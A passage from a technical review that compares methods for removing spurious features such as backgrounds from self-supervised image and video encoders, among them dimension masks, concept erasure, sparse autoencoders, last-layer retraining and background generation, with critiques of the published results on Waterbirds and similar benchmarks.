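| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 45.5 | 59.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

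The best setting improves every score, but the top-five average is always lower, and on Coloured MNIST it is 3.5 points below plain SimSiam. For SimSiam with LateTVG at its best setting, the paper reports average accuracies of 80.6% on Coloured MNIST, 70.1% on MetaShift and 54.8% on Waterbirds. All three are below the matching worst-group accuracy, which is impossible for a single model on a single test set, because an average over groups can't be lower than the worst group. With the top-five figures, which don't have this problem, the gain on MetaShift is 18 points instead of 37.

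On Waterbirds, even the best score is only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. An ordinary SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet, with no pruning, reached 79.3% on the same test. It also beat LateTVG's top-five average on CelebA, Coloured MNIST and MetaShift. The comparison between methods isn't fair, because the ImageNet encoder was at least as large and was trained on far more pictures, many of them of birds, cats and dogs. Still, the results suggest that LateTVG was mostly making up for weak encoders. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small by the standards of self-supervised learning.

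The baseline also depends heavily on how the linear probe is regularised. An L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the probe's weights, tends to set many of them to exactly zero, so the probe acts as a dimension mask learned from labelled data. On CelebA, the L1 penalty raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5%, an increase about twice the further gain from LateTVG at its best. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, reached 76.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from shrinking the probe's weights, and very little required removing dimensions.

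### Did pruning remove the background?

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained classifiers on the finished representations to tell pairs of groups apart. They used these classifiers to estimate spurious connectivity, and the error rates show how easily a feature can be decoded. On Waterbirds, LateTVG raised the error in telling backgrounds apart, for birds of the same type, from 9.4% to 13.5%. The background signal was slightly weaker but still easy to decode. The error in telling waterbirds from landbirds on the same background barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%, so LateTVG added little information about the bird.

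Hamidieh and colleagues also used Hard ImageNet to test whether LateTVG makes classifiers rely less on backgrounds. This dataset has 15 ImageNet classes in which the background often indicates what the object is. Four pruning settings lowered accuracy on the original test images from 79.5% to between 68.4% and 78.0%. Accuracy also fell when the object was greyed out, which the researchers take as evidence of less reliance on the background.

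However, the two scores fell by almost the same amount. SimSiam scored 17.9 points higher with the object visible than with it greyed out, and with LateTVG the difference was between 17.6 and 18.5 points. The object contributed about as much as before, while the classifier became less accurate. When the test instead covered the object with copies of its surroundings, the difference grew from 21.4 points to between 22.3 and 25.9, which gives the method more support.

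### What does the V-JEPA mask suppress?

The mask that Pallotta and colleagues learned for V-JEPA 2.1 in 2026 also uses no information about a spurious feature. Unlike LateTVG, it acts directly on the dimensions of a frozen encoder. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the representations of two videos generated from the same prompt, and let *M* be the mask. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{1 + \cos(z_1 \odot M,\; z_2 \odot M)}{2} - y\right)^2$$

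where *y* is 1 for a common prompt and 0 for a specialised one. The mask thus favours dimensions that stay the same when the generator repeats a common scene but vary when it repeats an unusual one.

This loss does not separate an object from its setting. If several videos are generated from one prompt for a mallard in a bamboo forest, all of them should contain both, so a dimension that encodes bamboo may be as stable as one that encodes the bill. In the reported tests, masking slightly improved agreement with human judgements of whether two videos share a location, which fits this reading. Pallotta and colleagues wanted to measure similarity between videos, which includes sharing a location. Their main experiments do not include a known spurious feature.

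The learned mask outperformed three other masks on the regenerated-video test, raising V-JEPA's AUC from 75.5% to 89.7%. Keeping the 329 dimensions with the highest variance lowered the AUC to 69.6%, while keeping 329 that overlapped little with the others raised it to 78.9%. A mask trained to make videos from the same prompt similar and videos from different prompts dissimilar reached 81.0%.

All of these masks, except possibly the one trained on same and different prompts, kept the same number of dimensions, so the choice of training pairs seems to matter a great deal. One could presumably use the method to suppress background features by marking videos of the same bird in different places as similar and videos of different birds in the same place as dissimilar, but one would have to specify the spurious feature in advance.

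### Choosing regions with class labels

Class labels supply some of that information indirectly. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, used them to train a classifier that selects parts of each image. Their method adds a second pathway to a convolutional network. At several stages, a small network looks at the feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly each filter responds at each position. It then outputs a grid *B* of zeros and ones:

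$$O = T(S(x)) \odot B$$

Here *S*(*x*) is the stage's output for image *x*, and *T* is a further set of layers. A zero in *B* removes every feature at that position, and a one keeps them all. The mask therefore selects regions, such as the mallard's head, and varies from image to image, whereas a dimension mask selects the same features for every image.

The classification loss trains the masks. "Self-supervised" in the paper's title means that nobody has to outline the birds. On datasets with misleading backgrounds, Alshami and colleagues also add a penalty that gradually pushes the share of positions kept towards 25% or 35%.

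AIM was tested on Waterbirds and on a harder version in which every training picture shows a bird on its usual background. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The ranges cover the versions of AIM tested with a sparsity target.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 95-to-5 split, no AIM | 95-to-5 split, AIM | No exceptions, no AIM | No exceptions, AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6 | 90.7–92.7 | 39.6 | 73.6–78.1 |
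| ResNet-50 | 71.1 | 76.0–77.3 | 41.3 | 40.1–52.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 36.5 | 38.1–38.8 |

The gains are large with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. With the two ResNets, they are about five or six points on the ordinary version and mostly negligible on the harder one. The ResNet-50's improvement is uncertain because its starting score varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points.

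Class labels make this problem easier than the label-free one, because the exceptions penalise a classifier that uses only the background. With equally common classes and a 95-to-5 split, the best such classifier has a cross-entropy loss of

$$-(0.95 \log 0.95 + 0.05 \log 0.05) \approx 0.20$$

It can lower this further only by using the bird. A contrastive loss has no such term, so keeping the bamboo in both views of the mallard helps match them whether or not bamboo matches the bird's usual habitat.

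When the training set has no exceptions, this advantage disappears, because the background alone can bring the classification loss to zero. AIM's gain with ConvNeXt on the harder dataset must then come from something else, possibly the ImageNet training, the added layers or the limit on how much of the picture the network may use. The limit suits these datasets because the bird often fills a small part of the frame, but it would suit a habitat classifier less well.

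Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of a heatmap explaining the network's decision fell on the bird. The version that was most accurate on the ordinary dataset raised this share from 68.3% to 75.0%. Another version lowered it to 63.0% but still had a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%. So better accuracy did not always come with more focus on the bird, at least as measured by these heatmaps.

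AIM did little visible harm to accuracy on ordinary tasks. ConvNeXt's accuracy at naming 200 bird species stayed within a point of its original 87.9%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose by about one point. But each network was trained for the task it was tested on, so the experiments don't show how well a network trained to mask backgrounds would work if someone later used it to identify habitats.

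### Removing filters and frequencies

The remaining methods require someone to know what the spurious feature is. Kauffmann and colleagues learned from their BiLRP audit that CLIP relied on text, so they removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. This restored CLIP's accuracy on the trucks with an added logo. Accuracy on the original pictures rose slightly, from 85.0% to 85.2%.

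They selected the feature maps by their response to text rather than by truck accuracy, which reduces the risk that the gain comes from tuning to the test. Working at an early layer may also have helped, since text is more likely to be mixed with other content in later layers. However, their main results don't include CLIP's performance on any other task after the removal. CLIP might well become worse at recognising a shop from its sign or a medicine from its packet, and filters that respond to letters may also respond to other fine strokes.

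Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the encoder rather than each classifier separately, because one correction then benefits every later task. This is persuasive for a feature that no later task will need. But text is spurious for garbage trucks and essential for signs, so permanently suppressing it in the encoder leaves every user with less information about text, including those who need it.

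Kauffmann and colleagues' study of factory inspection gives a second example, with a mask over frequencies. One simple detector flagged a product as defective if its picture differed too much from pictures of sound products. The detector relied partly on very fine detail unrelated to defects. When the researchers resized the pictures with a smoother method, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

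Blurring the pictures first removed most of the fine detail and brought the score back to 0.93. It also raised the score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, from 0.85 to 0.96. Blurring works well here because images can already be separated by frequency, and the unwanted signal is at the high-frequency end. It would presumably make hairline scratches harder to detect, since they also consist of fine detail.

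### Cutting the dimensions that reveal gender

The closest parallel to the masks in MetaMask is a mask on the dimensions of CLIP's final output, which *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) applies to image search. CLIP's search results favoured pictures of men even when the query didn't mention gender. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), about 64% of the pictures retrieved for such queries on one test set showed men. Bias here is usually measured as the normalised difference between the numbers of men and women, which would be 0.28 if the rest of the pictures showed women.

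To reduce the bias, *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* uses gender-labeled images to estimate the mutual information between each dimension and gender. It then removes the *m* dimensions with the highest estimates from both the image and text vectors. This is a binary dimension mask that explicitly targets gender.

Later comparisons suggest that the mask has to be large. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) reports that the method is more effective when it removes more dimensions. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023) removed 312 dimensions, a number chosen to reduce bias while preserving search quality, and plotted this trade-off for 100 to 500 removed dimensions. A common version of CLIP has 512 dimensions, so if the comparison used that version, the mask discarded about three-fifths of them.

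Redundancy would explain why such a large mask is needed. If the feature and the noise are normally distributed, each of the ten noisy copies in the earlier example has a mutual information of 0.35 nats with the feature, so the method ranks them equally and has to remove all ten. If rotation spreads the feature evenly over 512 uncorrelated dimensions, each has a mutual information of only about 0.001 nats, and the ranking would mostly reflect estimation error.

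Scoring dimensions one at a time also misses information that several dimensions encode in combination. In the earlier example with dimensions for bird, background and their product, the method would remove only the background dimension, although the other two together still determine the background.

The trade-off between bias and search quality is more informative than the bias score alone, because a mask can lower bias without working as intended. If a mask destroyed everything in the representation, the search would return random pictures, and its bias would match the share of men in the collection.

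### Building cleaner axes first

Instead of masking the original dimensions, several recent methods first rewrite the representation in terms of features that are easier to separate. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network trained to reconstruct the representation from a long list of activations, most of which are zero for any given image:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each activation $f_j(x)$ multiplies a fixed direction $d_j$, and *b* is a constant. If one direction corresponds to bamboo, setting its activation to zero removes its contribution from all the original dimensions. Unlike a mask on the original dimensions, a sparse autoencoder can remove a direction at any angle to them, if it learns that direction in training.

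*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) splits labelled training images by whether the spurious attribute is present. At each layer, it removes the activations whose average is higher by at least a threshold τ when the attribute is present. One version of the selection allows accuracy on the other groups to drop by up to 4% to improve accuracy on the worst group. Few of the other methods set such a limit in advance.

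The selection rule has a weakness when the labelled images are skewed. Suppose one activation is 1 for every water background and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for every waterbird and 0 otherwise. The two classes are equally common, and 95% of the images in each class have the matching background.

| Activation | Average on water | Average on land | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water background | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
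| Waterbird | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the rule removes both features, including the one the classifier needs. On balanced groups, the waterbird activation has a difference of zero, so the rule keeps it. Mutual information has the same weakness, since a perfect bird dimension scores 0.49 on the skewed data, compared with only 0.69 for the background dimension itself.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) replaces the autoencoder with a statistical decomposition. It splits CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors into 50 concepts, removes those that describe the spurious feature and rebuilds the vectors from the rest. On Waterbirds, this improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6% and narrowed the gap between worst-group and average accuracy by 17.8%, with no classifier trained on the birds. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, accuracy rose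 from 6.23% to 18.8%, which is still very low.

As a control, the study also rebuilt the vectors from all 50 concepts. On Waterbirds, the average accuracy of these vectors was similar to that of the originals, so compression alone doesn't account for the improvement there. Few of the masking experiments include such a control.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the idea to CLIP's weights. Any weight matrix *W* is a sum of simple parts:

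$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vector $u_k$ is an output direction, $v_k$ is the input direction that triggers it, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ sets how strongly. The method assigns concepts to these vectors and sets $\sigma_k$ to zero where the concepts relate to backgrounds. The paper reports significant improvements in overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

These methods all use CLIP, where captions make it easy to name directions. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its directions would have to be named using labelled images or by people looking at examples. The selection rule based on average activations needs only labelled images and should work for DINOv2 too, but success with CLIP doesn't show how cleanly a sparse autoencoder would separate bird from background in DINOv2.

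### Erasing a direction

If the aim is only to remove one known attribute, it isn't necessary to find a complete set of clean axes. Linear concept erasure looks for the directions that reveal the attribute and removes those. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates them with a formula. Let μ be the average representation, Σ the covariance matrix of its dimensions, and *a* the vector of covariances between each dimension and the attribute. For an attribute with two values, and assuming Σ can be inverted, the erased representation is

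$$h' = h - \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\; a$$

Every dimension of *h*′, and every weighted sum of dimensions, has zero covariance with the attribute, so a linear probe for the attribute can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula. Among all linear corrections with this property, LEACE changes the representation least in mean squared distance.

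In the example with ten noisy copies of a background feature, the formula subtracts the average of the ten dimensions from each one. This removes all the linear information about the background and leaves nine directions intact. In the rotation example, the formula removes the right direction whatever the angle of rotation.

Erasing an attribute with more values takes more directions, up to one fewer than the number of values. Erasing information about which of 34 medical centres a tissue slide came from would therefore take up to 33 directions. Those directions are a small part of a representation with a thousand dimensions, but they could hold a lot of biological information if the centres treat different diseases.

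Skewed data causes trouble here too. Suppose the representation has one dimension for bird type, *c*, and one for background, *s*, each equal to ±1 with a correlation of 0.9. LEACE then turns (*c*, *s*) into

$$(c - 0.9s,\; 0)$$

The formula removes the background dimension, but it also removes 81% of the bird dimension's variance, because bird type predicts the background in this dataset. The remaining dimension is the same mixed one as in the earlier decorrelation example, with the same difficulty for birds on their usual background. Fitting the formula to balanced groups gives (*c*, 0), as intended. LEACE therefore needs background labels and, for this purpose, images in which background and bird type are unrelated.

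LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the representation also contains the product *cs*, LEACE does not change that dimension on balanced data, so a nonlinear classifier can still recover the background, as it can after masking.

Some evidence suggests that linear corrections suit CLIP. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses linear structure in models trained on images and text to build representations that ignore the background. On Waterbirds, it reports better results than every method it compares against. Accuracy was almost the same whether 5% of the training images broke the usual pairing of bird and background or none did. This is a clear advantage over methods that learn from those exceptions, although the result doesn't test LEACE.

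### Retraining the last layer

The simplest alternative, Deep Feature Reweighting, leaves the representation unchanged and retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. The balanced DINOv2 probes described earlier use this method. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it in 2022 and found that networks that rely on spurious features often learn the core features too, which Alshami and colleagues also note.

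The new classifier can give the background direction a weight of zero, whatever its angle, so redundancy and entanglement matter much less than they do for a mask. In the toy model of connectivity, balanced groups were enough to make a least-squares classifier do this, so erasing the background beforehand would add nothing.

The method works only if the encoder represents the bird. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that balancing the last layer's training data is not enough for self-supervised encoders, because many of their linear probes did badly even though all were trained on balanced data. Their results support this for small encoders trained from scratch. But with ImageNet encoders, balanced probes on Waterbirds reached 78.8% for SimCLR and 81.1% for CLIP, compared with 84.3% for a supervised network. The quality of the encoder seems to matter more than whether its training used labels.

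Last-layer retraining also needs some examples that break the pattern. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) reduces the need for group labels by giving more weight to examples that an earlier classifier gets wrong. In the *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* comparison, AFR with CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on the ordinary Waterbirds split. The table has no AFR result for the version without pattern-breaking examples, where a classifier that used only the background would label every training picture correctly.

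Retraining the classifier leaves the encoder unchanged, so someone else can still train a habitat classifier on it, but each new bird task needs its own balanced data. LEACE needs the background labels only once, but afterwards a linear habitat classifier would do no better than guessing. Erasure or masking is more useful when nobody will train a classifier, as in image search, or when later users won't have group labels.

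### Are the comparisons like for like?

The published Waterbirds results come from experiments that differ in almost every respect, including the encoder. The last column gives the share of the worst group's errors each method removed, which adjusts for the different starting error rates.

| Method | Information about the pictures | Encoder | Worst-group accuracy before and after (%) | Errors removed |
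|---|---|---|---|---|
| LateTVG, best setting | None in pre-training, groups for the probe | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 48.3 → 56.3 | 15% |
| AIM | Class labels | ResNet-50 | 71.1 → 77.3 | 21% |
| AIM | Class labels | ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6 → 92.7 | 60% |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups | DINOv2 ViT-S | 72.7 → 90.4 | 65% |

The two AIM rows use the same method and dataset but different encoders, so they show how misleading a comparison across encoders can be. Comparing results on the same encoder gives a better idea of the value of group labels. Alshami and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for a ResNet-50 trained with group labels to minimise the worst group's loss, which is 14 points higher than their best ResNet-50 with AIM, trained with only class labels.

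LateTVG also depends more on group labels than its training suggests. Its probes used balanced groups, so its score reflects both pruning and last-layer retraining. Choosing the pruning setting by worst-group accuracy also requires group labels. Plain SimSiam's probes used balanced groups too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but LateTVG had extra settings to choose from.

Researchers could compare a dimension mask, a sparse autoencoder, LEACE and last-layer retraining on the same frozen encoder, such as DINOv2, and the same set of images labelled for both bird and background. Each method would use the same number of labels, and a random mask of the same size as the learned one would serve as a control. Training a habitat classifier on each resulting representation would measure how much each method harms a task that needs the background.

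## Does changing the data or the training task work better than masking?

A dimension mask can't restore a feature that the encoder never learned, such as the mallard's bill. Changing the data or the training task can help the encoder learn that feature, by removing the bamboo from the pictures or by making the bamboo useless for the task.

### Erasing whatever makes the task easy

Minderer and colleagues remove shortcuts with a second network, which they call a lens. The lens turns a picture *x* into a slightly altered picture *L*(*x*), and the encoder *f* has to solve the pretext task on the altered version. The encoder learns to lower the task loss as usual, while the lens learns to minimise

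$$-\mathcal{L}_{task}\big(f(L(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert x - L(x)\rVert^2$$

where *y* is the correct answer, such as the angle of rotation. This rewards edits that cause mistakes and penalises changes to pixels, so a larger λ allows only smaller edits. Nobody has to say what the shortcut is. The method assumes that a feature the encoder can easily exploit is also one that the lens can easily learn to erase.

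The assumption held for the shortcuts planted in CIFAR-10. The lens raised accuracy to 76.8% with the arrow and 73.5% with the colour fringe, recovering about 90% of the loss the shortcuts had caused. The gains were smaller on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Linear-probe accuracy rose by 1.8 to 3.7 points across four pretext tasks, compared with 1.0 to 2.1 points for a standard form of adversarial training that alters pixels directly.

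The pixel penalty discourages the lens from erasing large shortcuts. If bamboo covers 60% of a picture and a logo covers 1%, changing both by the same amount per pixel incurs a penalty 60 times as large for the bamboo. The lens may also erase useful features. In the rotation task, it altered dogs' eyes and noses even at the largest λ shown, but altered their legs only when λ was much smaller.

The lens may remove details that a later task needs, such as eyes, so Minderer and colleagues ran each picture through the encoder with and without the lens and joined the two representations. For a fair comparison, they gave the baseline two copies of its own features. The features from the altered pictures alone also beat the baseline by 1.1 to 3.6 points on ImageNet, so the gain doesn't depend on joining.

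Joining the two representations protects performance on later tasks but keeps the spurious feature. A bird classifier could still use the bamboo information in the half that never passed through the lens. The lens therefore helps mainly by adding features that the shortcut would have kept the network from learning. Minderer and colleagues didn't measure worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much a probe trained on skewed labels would use the added features.

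With SimCLR, the lens lowered ImageNet accuracy at every λ tested. It mostly blurred pictures and faded their colours, which SimCLR's own augmentations already do. But after fine-tuning, it raised the average score on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks from 48.8 to 51.5. Tasks about the structure of a scene gained most, from 33.8 to 40.2, while scores on natural photographs fell by about a point. Some of the features the lens suppressed were apparently shortcuts for one set of tasks but useful for another.

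### Giving the object a new background

When the spurious feature is a background, replacing it is a more direct remedy. A program cuts out the object and puts it in front of different backgrounds, so the two views in a positive pair share the object but not the background.

The toy model of connectivity shows why this should work. With ordinary crops, background had an eigenvalue of 0.80 and class had 0.56. If each view instead gets a random water or land background, the backgrounds match half the time and the background eigenvalue falls to zero. The class eigenvalue stays at 0.56, so class ranks first.

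Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this with an image generator. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Use the class label to find the object with a detector, then trace its outline with a segmentation model.
2. Generate four new backgrounds from text prompts and paste the original object back in. For Waterbirds, two prompts describe water and two describe land.
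3. Train an encoder, already pre-trained on ImageNet, with SimCLR's loss. Each positive pair consists of two different versions of the same object.
4. Fine-tune the encoder with class and group labels, first giving the groups equal weight and then minimising the worst group's loss.

Because step 3 never pairs a version with itself, a view with a water background has one possible partner on water and two on land. In the toy model, the background eigenvalue is 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. Products of representations can't reproduce a pattern with a negative eigenvalue, so the best embedding leaves the background out.

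Yadav and colleagues compared the full method with others on Waterbirds, MetaShift, and fox and wolf pictures from the NICO++ dataset. The fox and wolf test pictures show autumn and dimly lit scenes, which neither the training pictures nor the prompts included.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
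| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| New backgrounds, full method | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, generating backgrounds worked barely better than retraining the last layer, which needs no generator. Waterbirds should also suit background generation unusually well, since its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

MetaShift gives the best support for generating new training pictures. Its training photographs show cats only on beds and sofas and dogs only beside benches and bicycles, and the generator supplies the missing combinations. Generation beat last-layer retraining by nearly nine points. It beat a method that recombines parts of existing training pictures, which reached 78.3%, by about three points. With only 460 test pictures, the worst group's accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

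Removing the contrastive stage lowered accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 89.6%. Minimising the worst group's loss on the original pictures gave 91.6%, so the generated pictures seem to help only when training pairs them. Using one learning rate for all layers during fine-tuning caused a larger drop, to 85.8%. Yadav and colleagues report no probe of the encoder straight after the contrastive stage, which would have shown how much of the background it still represented.

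The paper's group counts also seem inconsistent with its method. It assigns each generated picture to a group by its new background, which should raise the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to more than 2,000. But its table lists 280, exactly five times the original number, as if the new pictures had kept their old background labels. This matters only if training also used those labels, because the fine-tuning stage would then have weighted the wrong groups.

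### Making the loss harder to satisfy

Implicit feature modification alters the embeddings of images, not the images themselves. Robinson and colleagues shift the embeddings by up to a distance ε in the direction that most increases the contrastive loss. The encoder has to match the views despite this shift.

The worst shift has a simple form. Let *v* be the embedding of one view, scaled to length 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to its partner points along −*v*, and the gradient with respect to each negative points along *v*. The worst shift therefore moves the partner away from *v* and the negatives towards it, which changes every similarity by exactly ε. If $s^+$ is the similarity to the partner and $s_i^-$ the similarity to negative *i*, the perturbed loss is

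$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

In the earlier batch with a mallard and a gull, the similarities were 0.8 for the partner and 0.3 and 0.1 for the negatives, and the loss at τ = 0.5 was 0.48. With ε = 0.1, the similarities become 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.65. The pull towards the partner is proportional to 1 − *p*, which grows from 0.38 to 0.48. Training uses the average of the ordinary and perturbed losses.

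Robinson and colleagues describe the shift as removing the features that the encoder currently uses, so that it has to learn others. The formula supports a weaker reading. Dividing the top and bottom by the partner's term gives

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_i e^{(s_i^- - s^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

This is the ordinary loss with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or about 1.5 times in the example. As the number of negatives grows, the difference between the two losses approaches the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$, so the same encoders minimise both, and an encoder that represents only colour can still be optimal. Any benefit must come from finite batches or from how training proceeds, for example because the pull towards the partner lasts longer once the encoder has nearly solved the task using colour.

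The method had some benefit in practice. On the generated images with known colours, shapes and textures, it improved linear-probe accuracy on all three features at each of three temperatures, whereas lower temperatures and harder negatives had improved accuracy on one feature while reducing it on another. On ImageNet-100, it raised the accuracy of MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1% over five runs. On lung scans, the share of variance in one measure of breathing that a linear model could explain rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but not every outcome improved significantly.

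These results show that the encoder learned more features, but not that a later classifier relied less on a spurious one. Colour, shape and texture were independent in the test images, and Robinson and colleagues' main experiments don't include data where one feature misleads a classifier about another.

### Showing the slow pictures more often

Zhu and colleagues' learning-speed sampling favours images whose two views the encoder learns to match slowly. The table shows its effect on their noisy version of CIFAR-10, where the type of noise usually corresponds to the label in training but not in testing.

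| Training pictures with their class's usual noise | SimCLR (%) | SimCLR with re-sampling (%) | DINO (%) | DINO with re-sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.1 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| 98% | 36.6 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 44.9 |
| 99% | 29.7 | 31.6 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| 99.5% | 23.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 32.9 |

Re-sampling helped in every case, and it also helped Barlow Twins and SimSiam. But the choice of training method made a larger difference, since DINO without re-sampling beat SimCLR with it in every case. SimCLR's gain from re-sampling shrank from about four points to one as the exceptions became rarer, presumably because there were fewer informative images to repeat.

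The effects were modest on real data. In CelebA, the probe correctly classified 38.9% of blond men, up from 37.2%. In a chest X-ray collection, the probe correctly classified 34.8% of healthy scans from the oldest patients, up from 31.6%. The probes were trained on the same skewed data as the encoders, so training them on better data might have helped more.

Zhu and colleagues say that their re-sampling method beats JTT, a supervised method, but the accuracies they quote for JTT rise from 24.7% to 42.2% as the spurious correlation gets stronger. They probably printed the JTT figures in reverse order. If those figures are reversed, re-sampling is more accurate at the first three correlation levels and JTT is slightly more accurate at 99.5%.

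### Batches in which the background is no help

Earlier work tried filling each batch with pictures that share a known attribute, such as a bamboo forest, so that the model can't use it to match views. This normally requires labels for the attribute. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, try to infer the attribute from unlabelled pictures. Two of them, Qiang and Li, also co-wrote *MetaMask*.

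They treat one view in each positive pair, the anchor, as a label for the other view. Their causal model is

$$x^+ = F(s, x^{label}) + \epsilon$$

where $x^{label}$ is the anchor, $x^+$ is the other view, *s* is a hidden spurious variable such as background or style, and ε is noise. The link between *s* and the anchor can vary from batch to batch. Qiang and colleagues want batches in which the two are independent:

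$$p(x^+, x^{label}, s) = p(x^+ \mid x^{label}, s)\, p(x^{label})\, p(s)$$

They call this a post-intervention distribution, because it is what the data would look like if someone had set *s* without regard to the anchor. They prove that an encoder trained on such batches has the lowest worst-case loss if *s* and the anchor can both be recovered from $x^+$ and the possible environments are diverse enough. The proof shows that this encoder never does worse than guessing, whereas an encoder trained on other batches does worse than guessing in at least one environment.

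To infer *s*, they train a variational autoencoder to reconstruct $x^+$ from the anchor and *s*. They then use the propensity score, which medical statisticians use to compare patients who were equally likely to receive a treatment. The score for a given *s* is a list of the probabilities that *s* came with each anchor. Suppose *s* is a forest, with densities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 under three anchors showing a mallard in a forest, a crow in a forest and a gull at sea. Dividing by their sum gives a score of (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). The mallard and the crow both get 0.47, so they can share a batch, while the gull goes into another.

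The sampling works only if the autoencoder's *s* really is the spurious variable. Qiang and colleagues assume that *s* follows an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, with parameters that depend on the anchor and the batch. They then prove that the model's parameters are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to a linear transformation, under three conditions:

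- The noise must not destroy information permanently. Formally, its characteristic function is zero almost nowhere.
- The statistics that describe each coordinate of *s* must be differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent.
- The distribution of *s* must vary enough. With *n* coordinates and *k* statistics for each, there must be *nk* + 1 combinations of anchor and batch whose parameters differ in *nk* independent directions. For ten coordinates with two statistics each, that means 21 combinations.

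The implementation appears to violate the linear independence condition. It sets each statistic to a learned constant times the coordinate, and two multiples of the same coordinate are never linearly independent. The theorem could then apply only with one statistic per coordinate.

Even if every condition holds, the theorem doesn't show that *s* is the background. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that *s* is only "conditionally identified" given their assumption about its distribution. There is also reason to doubt that *s* is the background, because the anchor is a whole picture and usually shows the bamboo already. To reconstruct the other view, the autoencoder mainly needs *s* to supply what the anchor lacks, such as how the augmentation cropped and recoloured that view.

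The proof that matched batches have the desired independence is also flawed. Its conclusion is that the anchor's distribution given *s* is the same as in the original data, but independence requires that this distribution no longer depend on *s*. The intuition still holds in the simplest case, because a background shared by a whole batch can't depend on the anchor.

The method still improved results on ordinary benchmarks. With 1,000 epochs of training, it raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 70.5% to 73.7% for SimCLR and from 73.3% to 75.9% for Barlow Twins. The tests with known spurious features are more relevant here.

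| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary batches | Matched batches |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, Waterbirds, average | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| SimCLR, Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2 | 24.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, Waterbirds, worst group | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| SimCLR, Coloured MNIST with ten digits | 12.7 | 23.5 |
| Masked autoencoder, Coloured MNIST with ten digits | 15.1 | 24.9 |

Every score improved, but the classifiers still depended heavily on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, SimCLR with matched batches classified a quarter of the worst group correctly, compared with half for random guessing. The causal model may contribute little to the gain, since batches of similar pictures also provide harder negatives. Grouping pictures by a simple measure such as average colour would be a useful control.

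### How do these methods compare with masks?

None of these five papers includes a learned dimension mask in its main comparisons, so they provide no direct test of whether changing the data or the training task works better than masking. The methods differ clearly in what they require and what they put at risk.

| Method | What someone must know beforehand | Redundant copies of the feature | Information lost to later tasks | Extra cost |
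|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMask | Nothing | The mask must lower each copy's weight | Little, since users keep all of *h* | Epochs about 2.5 times as long |
| Lens | Nothing | Erased in the altered picture, kept in the original | Little, since users keep both versions | A small extra network and two encoder passes per picture |
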